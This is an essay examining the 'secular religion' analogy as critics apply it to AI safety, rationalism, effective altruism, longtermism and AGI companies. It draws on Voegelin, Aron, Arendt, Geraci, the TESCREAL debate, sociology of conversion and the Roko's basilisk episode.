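# The secular religion analogy applied to AI safety, rationalism and longtermism

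## What it means to call a secular movement a religion

A secular religion is a movement without a god that is said to do for its members what a religion does, such as giving history a meaning and promising salvation. European writers developed the idea in the 1930s and 1940s to explain the appeal of communism and Nazism. Critics now apply it to people who fear advanced artificial intelligence, people who are trying to build it, and several movements close to both. Some critics use the term as sociological analysis and others as an insult, and it is often hard to tell which.

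### The movements under comparison

The rationalist community grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong, which he started in 2009. Its members study errors in reasoning and try to put probabilities on their beliefs. Many have concluded that AI could end human life.

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. It took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers at Oxford such as Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Its supporters donate money and devote their careers to preventing malaria, improving the welfare of farm animals, and reducing the risk of catastrophes, including those caused by AI.

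Longtermism is a view rather than a group. It holds that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Its defenders argue that people not yet born could vastly outnumber the living, so even a small reduction in the risk of human extinction might do more good than most charity.

AI safety is a research field and a political cause. People in it try to make AI systems behave as intended and to prevent disasters. They work in universities, charities, government institutes and AI companies.

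Those companies, chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or beats people at most intellectual work. Their leaders talk about curing diseases and creating great abundance. The heads of all three also signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

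A fair number of people belong to all five groups. But someone who buys mosquito nets through an effective altruist charity may have no opinion about AI, and many engineers at the AI companies have never read LessWrong. Yudkowsky and the companies disagree about whether anyone should be building AGI now. A critic who shows something about one of these groups therefore still has to show it about the others.

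### Voegelin and Aron

Eric Voegelin, a political philosopher then living in Vienna, published *Die politischen Religionen* ("The Political Religions") in 1938. A political religion, in the usual sense, is a secular religion devoted to a state, nation, class or race. *Raymond Arons Konzept der „politischen Religionen“* (Seitschek, 2009) explains Voegelin's reasoning. Voegelin took religion to be part of being human, so he did not expect it simply to disappear. He began with Egypt under the pharaoh Akhenaten, then traced how the *ecclesia*, the organised community of believers, broke apart into separate worldly states. The more these states closed themselves off from anything beyond the world, the more room they left for movements that acted as their own spiritual source and treated something within the world as divine. Followers of such a movement regard whatever helps it as true and anyone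 who stands in its way as a pest to destroy. Voegelin thought the phrase "Third Reich" echoed Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot who had prophesied a third and final age.

Joachim is also central to Voegelin's later account in *The New Science of Politics* (1952). Augustine had taught that history is fulfilled outside time, but Joachim placed the fulfilment within history, which he divided into ages of the Father, the Son and the Spirit. Voegelin argued that modern movements kept this scheme but removed God. Eschatology is theological teaching about the end of history and the final fate of humanity. Voegelin called the modern error the "immanentisation" of the eschaton, meaning the belief that people can reach that end in this world by their own efforts. He distinguished believers in progress, who are confident of the direction but have no clear goal, from utopians, who describe a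 goal without saying how to reach it, and he thought Marx combined the two. He called all these movements "Gnostic", after ancient sects that promised salvation through special knowledge, and he thought they attracted people by offering a certainty that Christian faith largely lacks.

There is also a philosophical objection here, that nobody can know the meaning of history as a whole because it isn't over. This counts against anyone who claims to know where history must go, but much less against someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at ten per cent and is working to lower it.

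Raymond Aron, a French sociologist, came to a similar idea from a different background. He was a liberal and an agnostic who was living in Berlin when Hitler took power, and he spent most of the war in London editing the journal *La France Libre*. In a two-part essay published there in 1944, he used the name *religions séculières* for doctrines that take the place of a vanished faith in people's souls and that locate the salvation of humanity in this world, in the distant future, in the form of a social order still to be created. A movement can fit some parts of this definition, which Seitschek quotes in full, and not others. Aron thought these doctrines appealed to people partly because millions in monotonous jobs, lost in big cities, had no other share in a spiritual community. He considered Marxism and Nazism the two great secular religions, the first rationalist and the second irrational,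 and he expected neither to last because fulfilment in this world always falls short of the promise.

In *L'Opium des intellectuels* ("The Opium of the Intellectuals", 1955), Aron turned to communism and its admirers. He compared the classless society to a promised age of salvation and the party to a church, though he added that the psychology was that of a sect. The militant believes he belongs to a small elect on whom everyone's salvation depends. He also learns to repeat successive official explanations even when they contradict each other, as they did over Stalin's pact with Hitler.

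Voegelin and Aron used nearly the same words for different purposes. Markus Huttner, whom Seitschek cites, describes Voegelin as deriving modern ideologies from a historical development and Aron as looking for analogies of structure and function between ideologies and religions of salvation. Aron's version does not depend on Joachim's influence or on any communist having read theology, but it is also loose. Seitschek collects several criticisms of it, including Harald Seubert's that Aron never had a precise concept of religion and Alain Besançon's that the followers of an ideology do not regard it as a religion. *In search of limits*, an article on Aron's use of the term, calls "secular religion" a weak spot in the work of a man who was usually careful with his concepts, and notes that he did not use it in his first critique of communism, in his 1938 doctoral thesis.

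### Cohn's five marks

In *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957), the English historian Norman Cohn studied the medieval sects that expected Christ's kingdom on earth. He described the salvation that such groups await as collective, earthly, imminent, total and miraculous. The faithful will enjoy it together, it will come soon and suddenly, and it will make life perfect rather than merely better. Supernatural agents will bring it about or help to. Scholars call belief in a transformation of this kind millenarianism.

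A movement without a god can meet the first four without any change to them. Revolutionary communism did at its most fervent. The singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes extremely fast. Some forecasts of it also meet the first four, when they predict that everyone alive will share in the end of disease and death.

Taken literally, the fifth mark excludes every secular movement. It can be loosened to "brought about by a power far beyond human control", which would admit the Marxists' laws of history and the superintelligent machine expected by believers in the singularity. But the looser wording would also cover an asteroid strike. Cohn's peasants expected an agent outside nature that was on their side, which is at least different from expecting a machine that engineers build and test.

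The rest of the list fits the AI movements unevenly. Buying mosquito nets is neither total nor miraculous. Longtermists care about the coming thousands or millions of years, which are far from imminent, although many of them believe that what happens this century will determine how those years go. A safety researcher who expects AGI within five years and thinks it will probably kill everyone foresees a change that is imminent and total, but no salvation unless the safety work succeeds. Aron's definition and Cohn's also conflict on timing. Aron's secular religions put salvation too far off for any living believer to check, while Cohn's sects expected it soon enough to see whether it came, so a critic who borrows from both can make almost any timetable look religious.

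### Function, substance and the shoe heel

Whether any of the five groups is a religion depends on the definition. Substantive definitions are based on what followers believe exists. In 1871, for example, the anthropologist Edward Tylor defined religion as belief in spiritual beings. Functional definitions are based on what religion does for people, such as binding them into a moral community or helping them face death. None of the five groups is a religion by Tylor's definition, but any of them might be by a functional one, as might nationalism and perhaps football. The phrase "secular religion" makes sense only under a functional definition, so anyone who uses it is assuming one.

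The theologian Paul Tillich tried to take a middle position by calling communism and fascism "quasi-religions". Seitschek quotes him as rejecting the term "pseudo-religion" because *pseudo* implies a deliberate, faked likeness to religion, while *quasi* implies an unintended but real one.

Hannah Arendt thought it a serious mistake to define religion by its function. She made her case in *Religion and Politics* (1953), written for a Harvard conference that year on whether the struggle between the free world and communism was basically religious, according to the introduction to the paper's Spanish translation, *Religión y política*. She answered that communism was an ideology, not a religion, and that the difference was more than verbal. She traced the functional approach back to Marx, who had treated religion as one ideology among others and refused to take what people say about themselves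 at face value. His successors in the social sciences had applied this method to Marxism itself, and were not bothered that both sides in the Cold War denied they were fighting over religion.

She objected that the method erases important differences. Max Weber had modelled his "charismatic leader" on Jesus, and later sociologists applied the type to Hitler. She thought the two men could be treated as the same only by someone who refused to listen to what either of them said. She also argued that history can be made to fit "secular religions" as easily as it had been made to fit Marx's class struggle, and that under such categories there is "nothing that cannot be proved and very little that can be disproved".

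Arendt's best-known illustration of this came later, in *Between Past and Future* (1961), where she compared the functional argument to calling the heel of her shoe a hammer because she used it to drive nails into the wall. She also denied that atheism can fulfil the function of a religion, because in her view a thing's content determines its function and not the reverse. This claim is stronger than the shoe comparison, and she asserted it more than she argued for it.

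Arendt had criticised the French writer Jules Monnerot's comparison of communism with Islam, and he replied in a letter to Henry Kissinger, the editor of the journal that printed her paper. In excerpts translated by the blog Conservative Tendency (2020) in *Jules Monnerot and the concept of "secular religion"*, he says that "secular" changes the meaning of "religion", and that the phrase may be "theologically absurd, but it is not sociologically absurd". He also argued partly from content, as Arendt had, saying that in Marxist thought the human species under a providential history plays the part of a god.

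Voegelin gave up the word. In the autobiographical reflections he recorded in 1973, he called "religions" too vague for the purpose because it mixes up people's experiences with the doctrines they profess. He still thought the experiences were the real subject.

The best defence of the functional comparison is that it may help predict how a group will behave. Whether a shoe heel can drive a nail depends on how hard and heavy it is, not on what the shoemaker had in mind. Similarly, someone who knows how sects behave might forecast how a secular group will react when its leaders reverse themselves, or how hard it will be for a member to leave. Aron described one such reaction in communists who repeated each new explanation of the pact. Sociologists of new religious movements (the neutral term for recently founded religious groups) also have findings on recruitment and commitment that could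 be applied to secular groups.

This answers Arendt's worry about proof only if the forecast can fail and comes from the comparison with religion in particular. A group that supplies its members' friends, housing and salaries will be hard to leave whatever it believes, whether it is a sect, an army or a start-up. If that dependence alone predicts how members behave, calling the group a religion adds nothing to the forecast.

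### Three claims in one word

Someone who calls AI safety or the pursuit of AGI a religion may mean that the group's texts or habits follow a religious pattern. Robert Geraci makes this kind of claim when he uses the phrase "Apocalyptic AI" for popular writing on robotics and AI that follows the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses. The evidence for such a claim is comparison, and the comparison needs a control. Many reports on climate change or antibiotic resistance also describe a crisis that a minority saw early and offer a better world if people listen. The likeness to religion is meaningful only if it is closer than the likeness those reports would show, and if the critic chose which features to compare before reading the texts.

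To claim historical descent is to claim that one movement inherited something from another. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make such a claim with their acronym TESCREAL, which presents seven movements, from transhumanism to longtermism, as a single lineage. Establishing descent requires evidence of transmission, such as letters, reading lists, funding, or people who moved from one group to the next. Resemblance is not enough, since two groups can develop the same pattern independently. Voegelin's account of "Gnosticism" shows how resemblance and descent can be confused. He drew his picture of the ancient Gnostics mainly from the work of one scholar, Hans Jonas, decades before most of the surviving texts were available in English, and he relied heavily on resemblance where he needed documents to link them to modern politics.

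Calling a movement a religion can also mean that its members hold their beliefs without good reason, and this is usually what makes the label an insult. To support this charge, a critic has to examine the arguments, find the premise that fails, and look at how believers respond to contrary evidence. Showing that the beliefs resemble religious ones or descend from them is not enough, and rejecting a belief because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. Astronomers, for example, expect the Sun to swell in about five billion years and leave the Earth lifeless. This prediction describes the end of the world, as many older religious teachings do, and the evidence for it is excellent. Even if the charge is correct, AI could still be dangerous, because a person can hold a true belief for bad reasons.

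## What comparison of the texts shows

### Geraci's reading of Moravec and Kurzweil

Scholars who compare writing about AI with religious texts usually start from the work of Robert Geraci, a religious studies professor at Manhattan College. He studied a small group of popular science books, chiefly two by the roboticist Hans Moravec, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and two by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Both men predict that computers will soon surpass human intelligence, and that people will then escape death by copying, or "uploading", their minds into machines.

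*Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2008) compares these books with Jewish and Christian apocalypses such as 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch and the Book of Revelation. In those texts, God will soon defeat the evil that makes good people suffer and found a perfect kingdom, and people will receive angelic bodies so that they can live in it. Geraci names three features that the ancient and modern texts share: alienation in the present world, longing for a new, heavenly one, and the transformation of people into purified bodies. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson 2019) adds a fourth, a dualism of mind and body. Geraci took his features from the apocalypses and from scholarship on them, which somewhat reduces the risk that he chose them to fit the modern books.

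*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2010) shows that the books fit the pattern closely. They split the person into a valuable mind and a body that holds it back. Their authors despair that people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades, and Geraci interprets this despair as alienation. The new world they predict is virtual, and intelligent machines spread from it through the universe, turning matter into thought. They expect uploaded people to live in robotic bodies at first and later in simulated ones. Moravec and Kurzweil even expect future minds to bring back the dead by simulating them.

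Geraci also finds the ancient belief that the outcome is preordained. In the apocalypses it is part of God's plan, while Kurzweil derives it from a "Law of Accelerating Returns", under which orderly systems such as human culture grow exponentially. Kurzweil openly acknowledges the religious side, calling the work a spiritual quest and writing of the need for a new religion.

The result holds for one genre, and even there some authors are exceptions. Kevin Warwick, a British engineer, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. The genre also didn't represent the views of engineers in general. When the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* ran a special report on the singularity in June 2008, most contributors thought it was a long way off at best.

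Geraci says that Western beliefs about uploading result from the wide reach of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic ideas, and don't merely resemble them. He supports this by contrasting the West with Japan. In Shinto, both natural and manufactured things have sacred power. Buddhists believe that the Buddha-nature is in everything, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that this includes robots. When Japanese factories introduced their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. Geraci thinks this background helps to explain why the Japanese welcome robots into public life.

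The contrast shows that people can give robots a religious meaning without expecting to leave their bodies. It is weaker as a control for the claim about descent, because Geraci compares American futurist books with Japanese factory rituals and the remarks of roboticists. A better control would be Japanese books that predict the future of AI, or Western books about some other technology. Geraci says the Japanese case needs considerably more data.

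He is concerned that religious ideas influence what the public expects and what governments fund, and does not use the likeness to argue that Moravec and Kurzweil are wrong. He says the ideas have this influence whether or not the predictions are accurate. Kurzweil, for example, spoke to Congress in support of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003.

### Ali on race and empire

Syed Mustafa Ali, a lecturer in computing at Britain's Open University, accepts much of this reading but thinks it leaves out race and colonialism. In *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"*, Ali (2019) objects to Geraci's phrase "our traditionally religious concerns" because Geraci presents concerns that belong mainly to white Western men as everyone's. Ali also asks what kind of body the believer wants to escape. Skin is one of the main markers of race, so a "purified" body without skin is not as neutral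 as it sounds.

Ali also complains that Geraci treats Islam as a source of a few old ideas about artificial people and ignores its role as Christendom's enemy. Joachim of Fiore, the abbot whom Voegelin placed at the start of modern political religion, identified Saladin as a figure of the Antichrist. Columbus held Joachim's views and hoped to free Jerusalem from Muslim rule. Ali concludes that apocalyptic thinking in the West has long accompanied conquest. He suggests that talk of existential risk from AI may be a strategy, perhaps only a rhetorical one, for keeping white people dominant while others challenge that dominance.

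Anyone can check the first of these points by counting who writes the books. The suggestion about strategy is much harder to support. Ali relies on a parallel between fears for the white race and fears for the human race, and on a line from Joachim to the present that is undocumented for the last few centuries. Geraci took the criticism well, writing with Robinson that it showed how much their field needs critical race theory. *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology* (Ali, 2024) has since extended the argument from theology into politics.

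### The same test on Yudkowsky

Kurzweil is an optimist, but many of the people whom critics now call religious are not. Yudkowsky argues that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone will die. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI head Sam Altman's home. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports that Yudkowsky responded by insisting that "only law can prevent extinction". *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, by the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan, says that Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research because nobody yet knows how to make superintelligent AI safe, and that he supports a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that build it anyway.

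Geraci's four features, with preordination as a fifth, give very different results for the two men.

| Feature | Kurzweil | Yudkowsky's present position |
|---|---|---|
| Dualism | Match: the mind is what matters and the body limits it | No match: the argument needs machines that outthink people, not a low view of the body |
| Alienation | Match: people learn too slowly and die too soon | Partial: he hates death, but he wants to protect the present world from the coming change |
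| Perfect new world | Match: a virtual paradise and a universe that "wakes up" | No match: an Earth without people |
| Transformed bodies | Match: uploaded minds in robotic or virtual bodies | No match: everyone dies |
| Preordained outcome | Match: a law of history leads to it | No match: governments can prevent it |

The table tests Yudkowsky's predictions but leaves out his hopes. In 2000 he wrote that the singularity was a good thing and that people should help make it happen. Brennan says he still shares the belief of AI's keenest promoters that minds descended from humanity should spread to the stars. If we tested these hopes instead, the parallels with religion would again include a new world and transformed bodies. But his case for a ban doesn't depend on these hopes, since someone who only wants human beings to go on living as they do now could accept every step of it.

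Yudkowsky's warning is closer to Hebrew prophecy than to apocalypse, because the prophets often gave warnings that people could act on. In the Book of Jonah, the people of Nineveh repent and God spares the city. But a doctor's warning to a smoker has the same form. A critic who turns to prophecy when the comparison with apocalypse fails can always find a match somewhere in the Bible. Arendt objected to the whole method for this reason.

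### The TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, cover much more than Geraci does. They introduced the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 and made their full argument in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They asked why so many companies are trying to build AGI. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary of the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, describes three kinds of source: writings by leading figures in the movement to build AGI, investigative reporting on the projects and their funding, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

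Gebru and Torres argue that transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism have four things in common. The movements share historical roots, and their present communities overlap. They share an eschatology in which AGI brings either paradise or doom. Discriminatory attitudes, including an obsession with IQ, are common among their members. And they have great influence because billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into them. Only the eschatology relates to religion, so someone could reject the religious comparison and still accept most of the paper.

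Gebru and Torres claim that all seven ideologies go back through transhumanism to eugenics. Early eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres describe a second wave in the 1990s, when new biotechnology seemed to make it possible to improve people within one generation. The main link between eugenics and transhumanism is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Globaia's digest of the paper lists later links. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were active in the 1990s among the Extropians, the first organised transhumanists. Some Extropians ranked races by intelligence on the group's mailing list in 1996. In 2002 Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people are having more children, among existential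 risks.

This evidence of transmission includes names and dates, and is better than any Voegelin had for his Gnostics. It is strongest for the line from the Extropians through Yudkowsky to the AI companies. Altman has said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. The evidence is weaker for effective altruism, which began with global poverty. The digest's example there is a scoring system, tested by the Centre for Effective Altruism, that deducted points from people with an average IQ. The idea is unattractive, but people can overvalue IQ without inheriting the habit from transhumanists.

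*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) warns that critics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. Gebru and Torres do allow for some variety, saying that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI even though many people in the race don't hold them. On the website of DAIR, Gebru's research institute, they make an even more cautious claim, that the framework motivates "much of" the goal of building AGI.

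A bridge or a medical device has a stated purpose, so engineers can work out what tests it has to pass. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do any task. They call such systems "unscoped" and urge researchers to build systems with well-defined uses instead. They add that companies can present themselves as protecting humanity from a future AGI while avoiding responsibility for the harm their products do today.

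The argument about testing does not depend on the history of transhumanism and eugenics. It would be just as strong if every transhumanist had opposed eugenics. AI safety researchers also worry that developers cannot anticipate everything a general system might do, but many of them hope to solve the problem with better methods, while Gebru and Torres want companies to stop building the systems.

### One faith or several

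Torres has since put more weight on religion. In the Religion News Service article they call TESCREALism a "secular religion", big enough to contain a "clash of eschatologies" between "doomers", such as Yudkowsky, and effective accelerationists, who want to develop AI as fast as possible with little regulation. Torres says the two sides disagree about timing but share the final goal of colonising space and building a civilisation across many galaxies. Torres also compares the singularity to the Rapture, cryonics to resurrection, and AI catastrophe to the final judgment.

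The last of these comparisons is the weakest. A final judgment separates the saved from the damned, but the catastrophe that Yudkowsky predicts kills everyone, including the people who warned about it. Torres had given a simpler account of the split in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* in June 2023, in which people set out to build AGI to reach utopia, and as it came closer some began to fear that it would kill everyone first. This is plausible as history and fits Yudkowsky's own career. It also describes people who changed their minds about a plan after thinking harder about how it could fail.

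Brennan replies that people can share premises without sharing a creed. A medieval peasant who listened to Republicans and Democrats would notice that both believe in voting and free speech, and could reasonably call this common ground "liberal democracy", but would be wrong to say that the two parties want the same things. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history, both assume that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange, but they draw opposite conclusions about what to do. Brennan adds that many effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism.

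Brennan concedes part of the point, telling Religion News Service that rationalists dislike Andreessen partly because their views are so close to his, just as Lutherans most dislike a different kind of Lutheran. The shared premises are important to a historian of ideas, but for a government deciding whether to permit a training run, only the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Andreessen matters.

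Torres has also described TESCREALism as a religion in which people create heaven for themselves in this world, which is close to Voegelin's charge against modern politics. Brennan answers that atheists have looked for meaning and hope in improving this world at least since the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister in it. The manifesto is an awkward example, since its signatories called their own humanism religious. The reply also works much less well for Kurzweil than for effective altruists who buy mosquito nets, because expecting to live forever and to revive the dead goes well beyond hoping for a better world.

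More recently Torres has emphasised the replacement of human beings. Jacobin (2025) reports Torres's view that many Silicon Valley leaders want digital beings to replace biological humans, and that this amounts to a preference for human extinction. Brennan objects to applying this to Yudkowsky, whom Brennan calls "one of the most profoundly anti-death people" they have met. Part of the disagreement is over whether an uploaded copy of a person is still that person, and therefore whether people would survive in a future of uploaded minds or would all have died. Comparing the texts cannot settle that question.

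Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores many strands in the history of AI that do not fit it. He also blamed the lack of serious academic engagement on Gebru and Torres's social media attacks on their critics. Torres answered that the concept is fairly new and increasingly used. Torres also said that whether it is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", and that there is good reason to be upset about a movement so powerful and dangerous.

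This deals with the idea's tone and popularity but not with the more serious complaint about history. Geraci and Robinson mention that the statistician Irving Good was writing about an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, more than twenty years before the Extropians organised. AI researchers were trying to build machines with general intelligence long before LessWrong existed. To show that the TESCREAL ideologies drive the race for AGI, Gebru and Torres would need to show that the race would have gone differently without them. Altman's remark about Yudkowsky is some evidence of that, but commercial competition and ordinary scientific ambition are rival explanations.

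The label has also spread into arguments about policy. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (2026), Nathalie Maréchal draws on Gebru and Torres to describe a "cult of AI" among billionaires such as Elon Musk. She says its members expect to merge with a nearly all-powerful machine and want to replace human labour and democracy with their own rule. Her targets are people building AGI. Andreessen, who invests in AI, had used a similar label against the other side that April, when he blamed an "apocalypse cult" for the attack on Altman's home.

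Maréchal gives good reasons to worry about Musk's power, and they would hold even if he had no beliefs about the future. Her evidence for the cult is weaker. To support her claim that believers expect to upload their consciousness, she links to an encyclopedia article about Kurzweil's 2005 book, which is not evidence of what the people running AI companies think now. She also attributes the belief that AI is the most transformative technology of all time to this worldview, but many people reach that conclusion by looking at what AI systems can do, and it has to be judged on that evidence.

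### What the AI debate inherited from Christianity

In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan separates the religious parts of the debate from the rest. He is a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of the longtermist organisations in Globaia's digest, but he finds more religious inheritance in the debate than Brennan does. He says that many cultures expect the world to end or be renewed, but considers it more specifically Christian to believe that history is the perfecting of mind, that this perfection is inevitable or near, and that reaching it may endanger everything human.

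His best example is Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest who thought that technological civilisation was building a planetary brain and that intelligence would eventually leave humanity behind. The accelerationists say something similar in the language of thermodynamics. Teilhard's connection to transhumanism is also documented, because Huxley wrote the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's best-known book.

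Moynihan also finds religious parallels in AI safety. Late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham distinguished what God could do with unlimited power from what he does within the order he has chosen. Moynihan compares this to the distinction between unaligned and aligned superintelligence. The likeness is striking, but he does not show that any AI researcher got the idea from Ockham, and anyone who thinks about a very powerful agent will soon ask what limits its behaviour. He is more convincing when he says that some people expect an aligned AGI to answer every important question and bring history to a happy end, as Christians once expected of the millennium.

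Moynihan argues that human extinction is a modern idea rather than an inherited one. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, because good triumphs and suffering proves to have had a purpose. After extinction, the universe carries on with nobody in it to care about good or evil. This explains why Yudkowsky scores so low in the table above, because his central prediction is extinction, the part of the debate that owes least to Revelation.

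Two German philosophers disagreed about what follows when a modern idea has a religious past. Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that the modern belief in progress was a secularized form of Christian eschatology and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that people began to believe in progress because the apocalypse repeatedly failed to arrive, which left them free to see history as their own work. But Christianity, he argued, had taught them to expect an answer about where history was going, and they stretched the idea of progress to supply one. On his account, the belief that knowledge accumulates can be sound even if the belief that history has a goal is not.

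Moynihan applies this to AI and concludes that the risks are real but that people should be careful about what they add to them. He admits that he may have made the mistake himself at the end of his book on extinction. The best use of a textual comparison seems to be showing a reader which premise to check first, because people may hold a belief that fills an old religious need more firmly than the evidence allows. For Kurzweil, that premise is the law that makes the singularity inevitable, and for some longtermists it is the hope of a final answer. Yudkowsky's argument depends mainly on whether engineers can learn to control a superintelligence before someone builds one, and the evidence on that comes from work on AI systems.

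## What observation of the communities shows

Sociologists of new religious movements observe groups and interview members to learn how people come to hold a belief and what they lose by giving it up, which comparing texts cannot show. The evidence on rationalists and effective altruists is more limited, and most of it comes from journalists and from members themselves.

### What sociologists look for

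*Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) followed the first American converts to the movement later known as the Unification Church. Its members expected God to restore the world to the state of Eden by 1967. Lofland and Stark had full information on 15 of the 21 people who had joined by mid-1963, and they proposed seven conditions for conversion. Converts had long felt some painful tension, tended to look for religious solutions, and thought of themselves as seekers. They met the group at a turning point, such as a failed exam or a move to a strange town. They formed a bond with a member and had few close ties elsewhere. People who met these six conditions would profess belief, but they gave their lives to the cause only after a seventh, daily contact with committed members. Several grew attached to members while they still found the doctrine odd, and Lofland and Stark described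 the last step as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

The full model did badly in later tests. *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (Snow and Phillips, 1980) found little support for it as a whole in an American Buddhist movement. *What Have We Learned from Process Models of Conversion?* (Greil and Rudy, 1984) reviewed ten case studies and singled out only two of the conditions, bonds with members and intensive contact with them. Later researchers also saw converts as more active. According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Conversion*, recruits usually acted of their own accord and often weighed the alternatives with some care. Most people who attended a Unification Church retreat never joined, and most who did soon left.

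Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, gives a wider list of features common in new religious movements. They consist mainly of converts, who are keener than people born into a faith, and many have a charismatic leader. Charisma is Max Weber's term, which the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Charisma* contrasts with authority based on tradition or legal rules. Members often draw a sharp line between "them" and "us", and outsiders often distrust the members. But Barker (2014), in *The Not-So-New Religious Movements*, warns that no activity is typical of new movements and absent from old religions.

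### Joining, leading and leaving

Many rationalists found the community through reading rather than through a friend. Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher at McGill University and Meta, found it at 14 through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a 660,000-word novel by Yudkowsky. She told The New York Times that the book attracts outsiders, such as a gay teenager in Kansas who gets no support from religion (*The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion*, 2025).

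Many friendships form afterwards. The organisation that runs LessWrong also runs Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley where people meet every Tuesday to discuss the *Sequences*, the essays by Yudkowsky that started the movement. A summer programme there, MATS, trains newcomers to AI safety research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco area without close friends, colleagues and lovers in the same office or at an AI company. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, admitted that hiring someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger. Transformer is unlikely to be hostile to the field, since its main funder is also a leading donor to AI safety.

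This looks like the part of Lofland and Stark's model that has held up, but it also looks like an ordinary small profession. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, and a place there can lead to a job at a company such as Anthropic, so an applicant may want the career without having converted to anything. Some recruiting now happens without personal ties. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes a gathering in Berkeley where people who normally make videos about romance novels or climate change got advice on warning their audiences about AI.

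Yudkowsky is the closest thing the rationalists have to a charismatic leader. Jessica Taylor, who used to work at his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recalls a colleague saying that humanity would have no chance without him. He has also influenced the AI companies. He introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010, and the Times names Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, among the people his movement has influenced. But both companies are building what he wants governments to ban, so any authority he has over them is limited.

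The community also differs from most sects in whom it treats as an outsider. A sect usually excludes the people it believes are destroying the world, but Brennan told Religion News Service about going to parties where "half of the party thinks that the other half is driving humanity extinct". Outsiders do distrust the community, partly because of claims of sexual harassment in group houses and some members' interest in eugenics, and Lighthaven's head refused to let the Times look round. But few new religions have been so close to the centre of an industry. Members work at Google and Anthropic, and in 2023 OpenAI board members with ties to the rationalists and effective altruists briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive.

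Leaving is probably hard for people at the core. Some researchers live with, date and talk online only to people in the community, and a tight circle of donors pays for much of their training. If they stopped believing in the work, they could lose their income and most of their friends at once. This is an inference from how the field is organised, and a count of people who left, and what happened to them, would be much better evidence. Some people instead lose money by acting on the belief. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) reports that he gave up shares that would have been his two months later.

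### Roko's basilisk

In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who knew it could exist but did not help create it, if necessary by simulating them after their deaths. On this argument, reading about the idea puts the reader in danger, so people named it after the basilisk, a monster that kills anyone who sees it.

Yudkowsky shut down the discussion within four hours. He wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would justify closing the thread even if the idea was false, "which is hopefully the case". His ban on the discussion lasted more than five years.

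The anthropologist Beth Singler studied the episode as implicit religion, meaning secular commitments and stories that work like religious ones but aren't called religious. Her article, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, takes its title from Blaise Pascal's wager, in which a person who is unsure whether God exists should believe anyway, because the possible reward is infinite and believing requires little sacrifice. Roko's argument has the same structure, with a threat in place of the reward. It also has the same flaw, since one can just as easily imagine a machine that punishes the people who *did* help to build it. Singler sets the logic aside and focuses on how LessWrong's members, who define themselves against religion, found themselves arguing about a being that judges the dead.

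She also records that many members dismissed the idea. Some thought its reasoning extremely poor, and others thought it was a ploy to get donations for MIRI. According to a later account on LessWrong's own wiki, outsiders had exaggerated the panic, and the ban had made the argument famous even though few readers had believed it. LessWrong has an interest in that account, but it fits the dismissals Singler collected. The ban is ambiguous, since it resembles both a taboo and a newspaper's decision to leave out details that might hurt vulnerable readers.

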